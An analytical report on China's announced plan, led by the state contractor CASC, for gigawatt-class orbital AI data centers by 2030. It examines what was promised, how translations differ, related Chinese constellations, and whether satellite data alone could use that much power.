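# China's plan for AI data centers in orbit by 2030

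## What an orbital data center is and who would build China's

An orbital data center is a set of computers on one or more satellites that does general computing work, powered by the satellites' own solar panels. By March 2026 SpaceX, Blue Origin and the startup Starcloud had asked the US communications regulator for permission to fly large fleets of them, as Marcy notes in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), and Google had published its own design. China's largest stated ambition dates from January 2026, when state media reported that the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state-owned main contractor for the country's space program, intends to build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in orbit by 2030.

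Chinese officials and newspapers mostly use a wider term, space computing (太空算力). In *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua applies it to any data processing, storage, analysis or decision-making on satellites and space stations. The term therefore covers both a camera satellite that discards its own cloudy pictures and a fleet of satellites that runs chatbots for people on the ground. The camera satellite is an example of in-orbit processing, in which a satellite analyzes the data it collects and sends down only the results. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) treats a satellite's own flight computer and an orbital data center as separate places to run a job, alongside computers at the ground station and ordinary data centers. A Chinese headline about progress in space computing may refer to either in-orbit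 processing or orbital data centers, but only progress on data centers is directly relevant to reaching a gigawatt.

### What a data center does, and why people measure it in watts

On the ground, a data center is a building full of racks of servers, storage and networking equipment, plus the machinery that keeps them running. Servers use around 60% of the electricity on average, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*. AI servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training runs huge amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work together for weeks and constantly exchange results. A single inference request needs far fewer chips, and different requests can go to different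 machines.

Operators measure the size of these sites by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run, and the grid connection stays the same while chips change every year or two. A watt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts according to NVIDIA's data sheet, so a gigawatt could power about 1.4 million of them if nothing else needed power.

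According to the IEA, traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW, and large AI centers can use more than 100 MW. The biggest have now reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW, which is more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. The International Space Station's solar arrays generate roughly 84 to 120 kilowatts, according to Space.com's *International Space Station at 20*, so generating a gigawatt in orbit would take the arrays of around ten thousand space stations.

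A data center's size in gigawatts can refer to the power available to its computing hardware or to the power the whole facility needs. Epoch AI ranks sites by the first, called IT power, and estimates that a whole facility needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much at its peak. Satellites also need more power than their computers use, because they have to run radios, pumps and steering. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, therefore counts only the electricity that reaches the computers. On that basis, a gigawatt takes 10,000 working satellites of 100 kilowatts each. A promised gigawatt could include considerably less power for computing if the plan doesn't specify which measure it uses.

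### The parts of an orbital data center

Most proposals use low Earth orbit, which the European Space Agency's guide *Types of orbits* (2020) defines as anything below an altitude of 2,000 kilometers. A satellite there circles the planet in about 90 minutes. On most such orbits, it spends part of each trip in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power and it has to run on batteries.

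The dawn-dusk orbit largely avoids this. The satellite travels roughly from pole to pole along the line between day and night, so the Sun stays to one side of it. As the Earth moves around the Sun, the pull of its equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day to keep pace, so the satellite needs little fuel for this. Marcy describes satellites on this path as sunlit all the time, which slightly overstates it. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) says, more carefully, that the orbit shortens the time in shadow. At the usual altitudes, many satellites cross the shadow briefly during part of the year, so they still need batteries, though smaller ones.

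Solar panels turn part of the sunlight that hits them into electricity. Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square meter, and no clouds block it.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. A data center on Earth removes it with moving air or water, but a vacuum has no air to carry heat off, so a satellite must pump its heat to radiators, large panels that emit it as infrared light. This saves water but requires a large area of panels. Chinese and Western reports often wrongly say that the vacuum itself helps with cooling. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) lists "vacuum cooling" among the attractions of orbit, and Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* (2025) describes the cold vacuum as a natural cooling system. A vacuum is an insulator, which is why thermos flasks have one in their walls. Deep space does help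 by being cold, because a radiator facing it absorbs little heat while emitting its own.

Satellites can exchange data with one another and with the ground by laser. Infrared light can carry more data in a single link than radio can, according to NASA's *Laser Comm*, and the equipment is usually smaller and lighter. Clouds and turbulence in the atmosphere disrupt the beam, so links to the ground are less dependable than links between satellites. But even links between satellites are slow by data-center standards. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, while each of Google's chips on the ground exchanges hundreds of gigabits a second, according to the company's orbital design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025).

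### Why anyone would compute in orbit

The simplest argument for orbital data centers is energy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth, and receives it almost without interruption. The comparison leaves out the cost of putting the panel in orbit.

Computing in orbit also needs no building land and no connection to an electricity grid. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects that to roughly double by 2030. (485 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 55 GW, so one gigawatt is a little under 2% of the total.) Developers in the United States are already building their own gas-fired power stations because grid connections come too slowly. Chinese officials make a similar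 case. Yu Guobin, of the administration that oversees China's defense industry, told a conference in April 2026 that high energy use, scarce land and cooling costs hold back data centers on the ground, Xinhua reported. But the hard evidence for a grid bottleneck is mostly American, and it doesn't show whether China is short of grid power in the same way. Turyshev's economic comparison uses the time it takes to add power in the United States as its benchmark, and he warns that applying it anywhere else requires local figures.

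The remaining reason is to be close to the data that satellites collect. A satellite that photographs the Earth can produce about 0.1 petabytes (100,000 gigabytes) a day, said Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, in China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). Ground stations cannot receive it all, and Li said less than 10% of it can be used effectively. A computer in orbit could detect a forest fire and send down a short alert. Chinese and American motives seem to differ here. SpaceX sees orbit as a way around limits on Earth, while China hopes to process data at the source, according to Xin's *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit* (2026).

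Being close to satellites doesn't help with jobs that start on Earth, though. If a user in Shanghai sends a question to a model in orbit, the data have to go up and come back down. For such jobs, the case for orbit depends only on sunlight, land and grid connections.

### Counting computing power

Chinese announcements give the computing speed of satellites but rarely their electrical power. The speed is usually in TOPS (trillions of operations a second) or POPS (quadrillions of operations a second). An operation is one simple calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

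The trouble is that these calculations come in different sizes. Computers store numbers in formats of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and formats with more bits are more precise but take more computing to process, as Epoch AI explains. AI models tolerate rough numbers well, so developers have moved toward the short formats. The same chip then has several speeds. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and at 3,958 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers, 59 times as many by Epoch AI's count. (The higher figure is a best case, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Without that shortcut it halves.)

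China's best-known computing satellites, the 12 launched in May 2025, have a reported combined capacity of 5 POPS. China Daily calls these "floating-point" operations, the kind that computers do on numbers with fractions, while Live Science calls them only operations. Together, the satellites match one or two H100 chips, or three at most, if these are 8-bit whole-number operations, and about 75 if they are 32-bit operations. The 8-bit reading is much more likely, because manufacturers normally quote TOPS for 8-bit work and Live Science compares the satellites with laptops rated at about 40 TOPS. A gigawatt's worth of H100s would manage more than five million POPS in the same 8-bit format.

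Live Science's numbers are also inconsistent, since 12 satellites at 744 TOPS each would total 8.9 POPS. The 744 figure is probably the top speed of the best-equipped satellites.

### The Chinese organizations

CASC builds the Long March rockets and most of China's large spacecraft, including its space station, and it makes missiles as well. It is a company, though one that the central government owns outright through the commission that supervises state enterprises. (CASIC, a second state-owned group with an almost identical name, is a different company.)

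On the government side, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial policy, telecommunications and radio frequencies. It oversees the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees the defense industry. The China National Space Administration (CNSA), the civil space agency, is part of SASTIND and represents China in dealings with foreign agencies. CNSA is much smaller than NASA and does not run CASC. Roughly, these three bodies set policy and issue permissions, while CASC builds and launches. Yu, who made the case about land and energy, is deputy director of SASTIND's commercial space department, so that case has support inside the government as well as among companies that sell satellites.

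Three organizations outside CASC have done most of the visible work on computing satellites. Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government set up in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a planned network of about 1,000 satellites. Its stated uses are civilian, such as fire alerts, crop monitoring and astronomy. But *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a paper from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, treats the constellation as part of China's military-space doctrine.

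ADA Space, a private company in Chengdu whose Chinese name is Guoxing Aerospace, runs a program called Star Compute. The company envisions 2,800 satellites, 2,400 for inference and 400 for training (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*). Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) has the oldest of the three projects, the Tiansuan constellation, which dates from 2021 and serves mainly as a test platform for other researchers.

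Counts of these satellites can overlap. Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space both claim the 12 satellites launched in May 2025 as the start of their own constellation, and Live Science merges the two programs into a single fleet of 2,800. Claims about which constellation was first are not much help either. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Xinhua credited ADA Space with the world's first "operational" space computing constellation and BUPT with the world's first space computing constellation. The satellites of these three groups are evidence of what Chinese engineers can do, but only weak evidence that CASC is carrying out its own gigawatt plan.

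### National plans and company plans

China has drawn up national five-year plans since 1953. The Communist Party's leadership first issues recommendations, the government turns them into a detailed outline, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts the outline in March of the plan's first year. It adopted the 15th plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026. Each plan contains a limited set of numerical targets, some binding on officials, and otherwise names the industries and technologies the state wants to advance. Ministries and provinces then write their own, more detailed plans, and budgets, state banks and public investment funds tend to follow the priorities.

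State-owned companies write plans for the same five years as the national plan and use the same wording, so a goal "for the 15th Five-Year Plan period" may come from the legislature or from a company's head office. The gigawatt goal came from CASC, about two months before the legislature adopted the national plan. No legislature votes on a company's goal, no public budget has to fund it, and the company can shrink or postpone it without explaining itself to anyone outside the state. But the government owns CASC and is its main customer, and a company in that position seldom announces something this large against the ministries' wishes. The goal is best read as a statement of what CASC would like to build and expects the state to support, which is much weaker than a national commitment.

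## What was promised and what would count as keeping it

CASC made its promise on January 29, 2026, at a conference in Shanghai for the commercial spacecraft industry. CNSA and the commission that owns the central state enterprises guided the event, according to Chinascope's *China Unveils “Space+” Future Industry Plans Under the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a summary of Xinhua's report. Their involvement gave the event official approval, but the plans were CASC's own.

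The government has made CASC the "chain leader" (链长) for commercial spacecraft, so CASC is supposed to organize the suppliers, customers and smaller firms around it. The law firm HFW describes the job as bringing commercial space companies into the centralized state system. In Shanghai, CASC listed five initiatives for 2026–2030. One was a program for future industries, which covered space tourism, space resources, space traffic management and digital infrastructure. CASC mentioned the gigawatt only under digital infrastructure.

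CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, carried a fairly full version of the promise. The whole promise is that CASC will build "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure", with a new architecture that combines cloud, edge and terminal technologies, to integrate computing power, storage and transmission and to support "space-based data processing and Earth-space collaborative computing".

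In computing on the ground, "cloud" means big central sites, "edge" means smaller sites near the user, and "terminal" means the user's own device. *抢占太空算力战略制高点* (Chen, Song and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' policy journal, applies these terms to orbit. In its scheme, the central cloud trains large models, the edge cloud does urgent inference, and the terminals clean up data as it arrives. An architecture with all three would therefore include ordinary camera satellites with a chip on board as well as data centers.

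### From a company's infrastructure to China's data centers

Most people outside China heard of the plan through a Reuters story, which ran under headlines such as The Star's *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions*. The headline attributes the plan to China, but the story attributes it to a company, CASC, and accurately quotes the key phrase as "gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure". The story then calls this infrastructure "the new space data centres", a term that appears in neither CGTN's version nor Chinascope's summary. It also cites "a five-year development plan", which readers could easily mistake for China's national five-year plan.

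Developing Telecoms' *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years* then moved further from the original wording, reporting that CASC was planning to launch "gigawatt AI space data centres". Another Reuters story on the same announcement, carried by CTV News, led with space tourism and mentioned the gigawatt figure only briefly, which is closer to the emphasis CASC gave it.

"Data centers" is a defensible gloss, though. The Chinese term translated as "digital-intelligence" is 数智, which combines the words for digital and intelligent, and in current usage the second half suggests AI. In April 2026 Zhou (2026), a Xinhua reporter, asked Li Jie of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, what space computing was. Li described it as infrastructure that combines computing, storage and data transport, which is nearly CASC's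 own description. Zhou explained in plain language that it amounts to moving data centers into space.

CASC applied the gigawatt figure to the infrastructure as a whole, which Reuters' paraphrase obscures. A generous count could therefore include the solar panels of every satellite in the network, even those that mostly relay data, and reach a gigawatt with far less than a gigawatt of computing.

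### Whose data the satellites would process

The English versions differ most on whether the satellites would process data from Earth. Chinese writers on this subject use 天数天算 for processing data from space in space, and 地数天算 for processing data from the ground in space. In the People's Daily article *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, described a progression from 天数天算 to 地数天算 and eventually to 天基主算, in which orbit becomes the main place to compute. In-orbit processing becomes an orbital data center at the second stage, when the satellites start processing data from the ground.

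Besides Reuters and CGTN, two other English versions help here: SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* and GMT8 Press' *Space tourism, resource development... Chinese businesses will develop more "space+" scenarios* (2026). The GMT8 Press version reads like a machine translation and gets the number of the five-year plan wrong.

| Version | What CASC would build | What it would compute |
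|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in The Star | "gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure" | Data from Earth, in space |
| CGTN | "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure" | "Space-based data processing" and joint Earth–space computing |
| SpaceNews | Gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space | Space data, in space, and joint space–ground computing |
| GMT8 Press | "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure" | "Sky computing", "earth computing" and "joint sky and earth computing" |

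The clumsiest translation is the most useful because it keeps three separate items. "Sky computing" is almost certainly 天数天算. "Earth computing" is most likely 地数天算, since Reuters, working from the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote of data from Earth processed in space. The remaining item is joint computing between satellites and the ground. If that reading is right, CASC did include computing jobs from Earth, and CGTN and SpaceNews lost that item in translation. Reuters kept only that item, the most ambitious of the three.

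CASC listed all three kinds of work but didn't say how much of each it would do. It could spend the five years on satellite data alone and still cite its own text to claim that it had kept its promise.

### What CASC left open

CASC gave no number of satellites, no orbit, no budget, and no date other than the five-year period. It also didn't say which measure of power the gigawatt refers to.

Even the "gigawatt" figure is approximate. The translations' "class" or "level" is a Chinese suffix (级) that indicates rough size, so a system of several hundred megawatts might qualify.

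It is unclear whether CASC has to finish by 2030 or only be building by then. Chinese planners commonly use 建设 for building, which can go on for years, and 建成 for completing. The translations of CASC's sentence all say "build" or "construct", which suggests 建设. TMTPost's *国星宇航与商汤科技共建太空算力星座* (2026) reports that ADA Space and the AI company SenseTime used 建成 with the year 2030 when they announced their own constellation in July 2026, so Chinese companies can commit explicitly to a finished system when they want to.

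CASC worded its other promises that day with the same care. According to CGTN, the company wants regular suborbital tourist flights but will only "gradually advance" toward orbital ones, and it promises feasibility studies for asteroid mining. By comparison, "build" is a fairly strong word, or at least stronger than "study".

Readers have resolved the ambiguity differently. HFW takes everything in the Space+ plan as due by 2030, but it describes the computing part as "enabling on-orbit data processing", which Chinese satellites already do on a small scale. SpaceNews took the statements as a sign of "broad strategic intent rather than confirmed funding and schedules", and noted that they fit the government's wider support for commercial space and AI. SpaceNews was right about funding and schedules, since CASC announced neither.

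### How binding the related plans are

Several other documents point in the same direction, and news reports often run them together. They bind different people to very different degrees.

The 15th Five-Year Plan ranks highest because the national legislature adopted it, but it appears not to mention space computing. CGTN's (2026) summary of the Plan's space content covers a national satellite internet constellation, reusable rockets, a universal "smart brain" for satellites, and missions to Mars and the Moon, but not data centers in orbit. Chen and colleagues, who argue for more investment in space computing, open with a passage from the Plan that lists aerospace among several emerging industries. They would surely have quoted a line about space computing if the Plan contained one.

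At the agency level, CNSA issued an action plan in November 2025 for commercial space through 2027. It provides for a national development fund and for opening state research projects to private firms, with a focus on reusable rockets and intelligent satellites, according to HKU's *China targets 2027 milestone for its commercial space sector development* (2026). These measures could help pay for parts of an orbital data center, but none of them sets a target for one.

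The city of Beijing's plan, also from November 2025, is far more specific, but it binds only the city's own bodies. Tao's report for the rating agency Dagong, *向太空延伸*, attributes it to the city's science commission and the committee that runs the Zhongguancun technology district. The plan is for data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers, each with about a million AI chips. If each chip drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, the chips alone would draw 700 MW, so each center would be gigawatt-class in CASC's sense.

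The city set out three stages:

- Through 2027, engineers solve the main power and cooling problems, fly test satellites and build a first constellation that processes satellite data.
- From 2028 to 2030, they learn to assemble structures in orbit, cut costs and build a second constellation that takes data from the ground.
- From 2031 to 2035, factories mass-produce satellites, which dock in orbit to form large data centers.

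Tao also says that the first data center "at scale" is due in 2030. The stages suggest that this would be something much smaller than a million chips, since the docking and mass production come afterward. CASC's gigawatt would therefore be early even by the standards of China's most detailed plan, if CASC meant a finished system. (Tao, incidentally, makes the same leap as Reuters' headline. He treats the city's plan as proof that China is the first country with a defined path to orbital data centers.)

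CASC's own documents, the January statement and a December 2025 policy document that Reuters covered in the same story, rank below these because they are a company's plans. According to Reuters, the policy document describes moving energy-intensive AI work into orbit, using gigawatt-class solar-powered hubs, to create an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. This is by far the strongest version of the promise because it combines moving work off Earth, gigawatt scale and a date. It is also the least well documented, because the English-language coverage traces back to Reuters. Reuters added that the document called the combination of space solar power and AI computing a "core pillar" of the coming national plan. Judging by summaries of the plan the legislature adopted three months later, the final version did not include that pillar.

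The remaining item, a feasibility study, binds nobody but may matter more than all the others. In April 2026 Yu Guobin, the SASTIND official who made the case about land and energy, disclosed that CNSA was leading the study, which concerns a "space intelligent computing constellation". *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育* (Cui, 2026) reports that the study's kick-off meeting and a meeting of its expert group had taken place. In China, experts use a study of this kind (论证) to debate whether and how to do a large project before the state approves it. If CNSA recommends a constellation and the central government approves one, the gigawatt a company hopes for could become a funded national project.

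But the study had only just started in the spring of 2026, so the state had not chosen a design by then, three months after CASC made its promise. At the same conference, Zhao Ce of the industry ministry spoke of "potential" opportunities and of problems with chips, links between satellites, power and heat. *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (Yang Jie, 2026) reports that experts there warned that affordable computing in orbit was still a long way off. In July Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily that there was agreement on doing space computing, but that how to do it was still being explored. A country that was going to put a gigawatt in orbit within four and a half years would normally be further along.

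### What has followed

CASC's most concrete step so far is a constellation called Lingjing (灵境), which it presented with Zhejiang province in Hangzhou in September 2026. It would have 1,000 satellites and cost about 30 billion yuan, or roughly $4 billion, according to Zhejiang Daily's *立足“人工智能＋航天”，规划实现千星在轨* (2026). The money has at least a legal home. A new company, Hangzhou Siwei, has 2 billion yuan in registered capital, with 49% held by the central state enterprise and 51% by the province, the city and the district, report Wang and Liu (2026), in *“灵境星座”数贸会首亮相，杭州AI向天延伸*. They add that work on the satellites has begun. The schedule is also definite: nine satellites in the first quarter of 2027, 60 more during that year and the full thousand in 2030, according to Yang Yiqi (2026), in *“灵境星座”全球首发，帮助人类看懂地球*. (Zhejiang Daily allows until the middle of 2027 for the first nine.)

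Lingjing has nearly everything that the January statement lacked, but it doesn't have the statement's gigawatt target. None of these reports gives a power figure. Its satellites would observe the Earth and use onboard computers to recognize floods and fires, work that Yang Yiqi describes as 天数天算, the processing of space data in space. For 1,000 satellites to supply a gigawatt, each would need a megawatt, which is around ten times the output of the International Space Station's solar arrays and more than anyone builds into a camera satellite. Lingjing could meet all its goals and still contribute almost nothing to the figure that made CASC's announcement famous.

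Beijing has two new institutions with similar names and different jobs. One, the Beijing Space Intelligent Computing Research Institute, opened in late May 2026 in the city's southeastern technology zone. Its backers include the rocket company LandSpace and, as lead backer, a technology park that the industry ministry and the city founded together, according to Jiang's *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* (2026). The institute will work on chips, laser links, energy and safety standards, and it aims to launch a pilot satellite by the end of 2028. In September it also started a project to link computers on the ground and in low, medium and high orbits, according to TMTPost's *天地一体跨域智算网工程启动* (2026).

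The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center opened in Haidian on June 29. Securities Daily's *北京加码布局太空算力产业* (2026) reports that the city's economy and information technology bureau approved it and that BUPT, the university behind the Tiansuan constellation, leads it jointly with companies. Its main job is to coordinate. It has a committee of 30 experts and an alliance with 108 prospective members, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). At the opening, its organizers released a draft standard for satellite operating systems and a trial platform that lets companies test their software on satellites in orbit.

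This kind of work has to come before a large system, and the pilot satellite's schedule gives a sense of the pace. If the institute launches the satellite on time, at the end of 2028, two years will remain to learn from it, design a production model, and build and launch thousands. CASC may be waiting for a different satellite, but I know of no earlier date for a Chinese test satellite on the scale of 100 kilowatts.

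The Pearl Constellation comes closest to CASC's wording. Orient Space Computing Technology, a Shanghai company, presented the project on September 13. It would move part of the ground's computing into low orbit and grow into a gigawatt-class system. Tests in orbit start in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Unveils New GW-Class Space-Based Computing Network Project* (2026). The company wants to rent out computing power and charge for inference by the token (the small unit of text AI companies bill by), so the plan is clearly to run computing jobs sent from Earth. Its 27 partners include Alibaba Cloud, the chip designer Biren, several solar panel makers, and two CASC institutes in Shanghai that specialize in satellites and their power supplies.

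But Pearl's dates are as tentative as CASC's. Liu Jingjing, the chief executive, said that the company would "gradually" build a global network by 2030 and that the first real deployment depends on China's rockets and satellite factories. Liu gave no year for the gigawatt target. China's rockets have improved since Reuters called the lack of a reusable one the country's key bottleneck. In 2026, Chinese teams recovered a Long March 10B stage at sea and a Zhuque-3 on land, according to Xinhua's *科学与健康丨聚力向新 推动航天事业更好造福人类* (2026).

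The Nebula (星云) plan of November 9 comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute and Chinese technology companies. According to CCTV's *“星云星座计划”发布 中国太空算力网加快部署* (2026), it would use Chinese technology throughout, from the chips to the satellites' applications, and customers would use computers in orbit as they now use a cloud service on the ground. CCTV gives no power figure, launch date or number of satellites for Nebula, so it doesn't belong among the gigawatt projects. The plan grew out of a "Space Cloud" initiative that the institute and more than 100 other organizations launched in May, according to CNIC (2026), one of the initiative's founding partners. CASC's "Space Cloud" is a different project with the same name, so news of one is not evidence about the other.

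The SenseTime and ADA Space constellation is mostly useful as a guide to scale. The two companies promise about 1,000 satellites and more than 10,000 "P" of computing by 2030. They don't state the number format, but H100 chips would need roughly 2 to 7 MW to provide that much computing. Even this fairly ambitious promise, from a company that has already flown computing satellites, amounts to less than 1% of a gigawatt.

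### Three readings of the promise

CASC's sentence can be read as a weak, moderate or strong promise. It's worth deciding which reading to hold it to before 2030, when CASC will be able to pick its own.

| Reading | What CASC promised | What would satisfy it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A network that processes data in orbit and might one day grow to a gigawatt | CASC, or a company it part-owns, runs linked satellites that regularly supply outside users with results computed in orbit |
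| Middle | A real start on a gigawatt system that also takes jobs from Earth | A funded project has a published design of about a gigawatt, and its first satellites, with at least 1 MW for computing, run jobs sent up from the ground |
| Strong | A working gigawatt-class system | Computers in orbit have at least 500 MW available to them and are running customers' jobs |

The thresholds are judgment calls. One megawatt would take ten satellites of 100 kilowatts each, which is too many to call a demonstration but only a thousandth of the goal. Half a gigawatt is about the least that could reasonably be called "gigawatt-class", and it would take 5,000 such satellites.

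The middle reading fits the January wording best. Under the weak reading, the word "gigawatt" would add nothing, and the strong reading requires a completion date that CASC avoided giving in public. Anyone who trusts Reuters' account of the December document has good reason to insist on the strong reading. If Lingjing stays on schedule, it will satisfy the weak reading well before 2030.

Outsiders can check most of this without CASC's help. Tao notes that a satellite of 100 kilowatts or more needs several hundred square meters of solar panels and a similar area of radiators, and objects that large are hard to hide. The US military publishes a catalog of the objects it tracks in orbit, so anyone can count the satellites, and the area of their panels gives a rough ceiling on their power. It is harder to tell whether they run jobs sent from Earth. The best evidence would be paying customers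 describing what they bought.

The verdict also depends on whose satellites count. As chain leader, CASC may well claim Pearl or Nebula as part of its achievement. Every Chinese satellite should count in a verdict on China, but only those that CASC builds or partly owns should count in a verdict on CASC's promise.

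## Choosing the work: satellite data or jobs sent up from Earth

The builder of a computing satellite first has to decide where its work will come from. A computer that searches its own satellite's pictures for fires can run on part of the few kilowatts that a commercial satellite's panels produce. A fleet that answers questions from people on the ground competes with ordinary data centers, so it needs as much power as its owner can afford to launch. CASC included both kinds of work in its January announcement without specifying the proportions, but only jobs sent up from Earth could plausibly use a gigawatt.

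In Chinese, the two options are called 天数天算 (processing data from space in space) and 地数天算 (processing data from the ground in space). Nearly all satellites today instead use 天数地算, collecting data in space and sending it to the ground for processing.

Most Chinese projects aim at 天数天算 (processing space data in space). According to *竞逐太空计算赛道*, an article in Science and Technology Daily (Guan, 2026), Zhao Hongjie, executive vice president of ADA Space, says space computing brings a move from 天数地算 (processing space data on the ground) to 天数天算. Zhang Tao, a professor at Beihang University and a member of the national legislature, also gives 天数天算 as the end point in the article, although he defines space computing as moving the core functions of a data center into orbit, which sounds like work for people on Earth.

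A project's business model doesn't always show which kind of work it will do. In July 2026, Fudan University and a Shanghai company announced Xingshu, a network of about 1,000 satellites. They intend to rent out its computers by the hour to energy, shipping and finance companies, much like a cloud service. But the network is for processing satellite data, Ling Xin reported in the South China Morning Post, and its listed services include weather forecasts, port monitoring and power grid inspections. The Pearl Constellation is the clearer Chinese example of 地数天算 (computing in space on data from the ground), because it would take over some of the ground's computing.

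The two kinds of work also favor different orbits. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting, so the light is dim and the shadows are long. Radar works well there because it supplies its own illumination, but ordinary cameras do poorly. A camera satellite usually flies over in mid-morning instead, in an orbit that regularly takes it through the Earth's shadow. A data center in a dawn-dusk orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, would therefore have to receive most of its pictures from other satellites.

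### The case for processing satellite data in orbit

A satellite in low orbit can send data to a ground station only while it is above that station's horizon. Zhao puts the useful contact time at about 10 minutes. Zhao told Guan that a single raw image from a very high-resolution satellite can run to hundreds of gigabytes and takes tens of minutes to send even over a fast link. At one gigabit a second, a 300-gigabyte image (2,400 gigabits) would take 40 minutes, or four passes. Sending it in one pass would require a link of four gigabits a second.

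Over a whole day the gap is much wider. Zhejiang Lab's Li Chao put one satellite's output at 0.1 petabytes a day, or 800,000 gigabits. Even if a satellite had a full 10-minute ground contact on each of its roughly 16 daily orbits, it would need a link of about 83 gigabits a second to send everything, and more than 8 to send a tenth. China's operators have fewer contacts than that. Wang Shangguang, the chief scientist of the Tiansuan constellation, told Guan that the ground stations are mainly in China, so data accumulate on board until the satellite next passes over.

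If the satellite sends only a fire alert, the time saved may matter more than the bandwidth saved. Li told China Daily that the usual route through a ground station can take hours or even days.

More ground stations abroad, relay satellites or laser links to the ground would ease the same bottleneck without much computing in orbit. And if a satellite deletes its raw images, nobody can reanalyze them later with a better model. These are reasons to send more raw data down as well as process it in orbit. A sensible operator would send the alerts first and then as much raw data as the link allows. The basic case for in-orbit processing is still strong, and it doesn't depend on computing in space becoming cheaper than computing on Earth.

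### When orbit beats the ground

Thummala and Falco, two researchers at Cornell University, have turned the choice between a flight computer, an orbital data center, a ground station and an ordinary data center into a calculation. They first rule out any place that misses a hard limit on delay, reliability, quality, cost or legality. They then score the remaining places from 0 to 1 on up to 15 measures, such as the energy each task uses and how often the link is available, and combine the scores into one number:

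U = (Σ w·s) / (Σ w) − λ(1 − φ)

Here s is the score on a measure and w is its weight. φ is the share of the total weight for which data exist, and λ sets the size of the penalty for missing data.

The first example is software that watches a spacecraft's systems for signs of a cyberattack and has to respond within 250 milliseconds in 99 cases out of 100. The ground station takes 600 milliseconds and the ordinary data center 320, so both are too slow. Of the two remaining options, the orbital data center scores 0.745 and the flight computer 0.742.

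That tiny lead looks like an arithmetic error. The flight computer was ahead by 0.806 to 0.801 before the penalty for missing data, and since both places lack data on the same measures, the penalty should have lowered both scores equally. It is safer to conclude that a job like this belongs in space, but that a separate data center adds little if the satellite's own computer can handle it.

The other example is AI training, modeled loosely on Google's orbital design. A data center on the ground scores 0.784, a cluster of satellites 0.675, and a mixture of the two 0.352. Thummala and Falco assume that training is cheaper in orbit, at $10 per unit against $12 on the ground, but the data center on the ground still scores highest, largely because it is more reliable and its link is always available. They invented the inputs for both examples, so the scores only illustrate the method.

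The conditions are more useful than the scores. Processing data in orbit works well when the answer is needed before data could travel to the ground and back, when the result is far smaller than the input, or when the link to the ground is unreliable. Some constraints override these conditions. For instance, a mission that can't replace its encryption keys at a location may be unable to process secret data there at any price.

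Fire detection fits these conditions well, unlike chatbot questions. But a satellite could still handle chatbot questions over a slow link, because each question and answer is only a few kilobytes, so whether to send them up depends on cost.

### Why satellite data can't fill a gigawatt

Li's figures also give a rough estimate of how much power processing satellite data could use. Li expects more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites to be in orbit by 2032, producing about 300 petabytes a day, and calculates that processing it all would take roughly 100,000 servers on Earth. At a kilowatt each, which is high for an ordinary server, they would draw 100 MW, or a tenth of a gigawatt. This estimate appears to cover every country's satellites, and it is for two years after CASC's plan ends.

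The estimate depends on what Li means by a server. If each one had eight H100 chips, the chips alone would draw 560 MW. But 300 petabytes a day spread over 100,000 machines is about 35 megabytes a second for each, and an ordinary server can usually keep up with that. Li presents the number as a sign of a shortage of computing power in space. I draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since 100 MW is about the size of one large AI data center on the ground.

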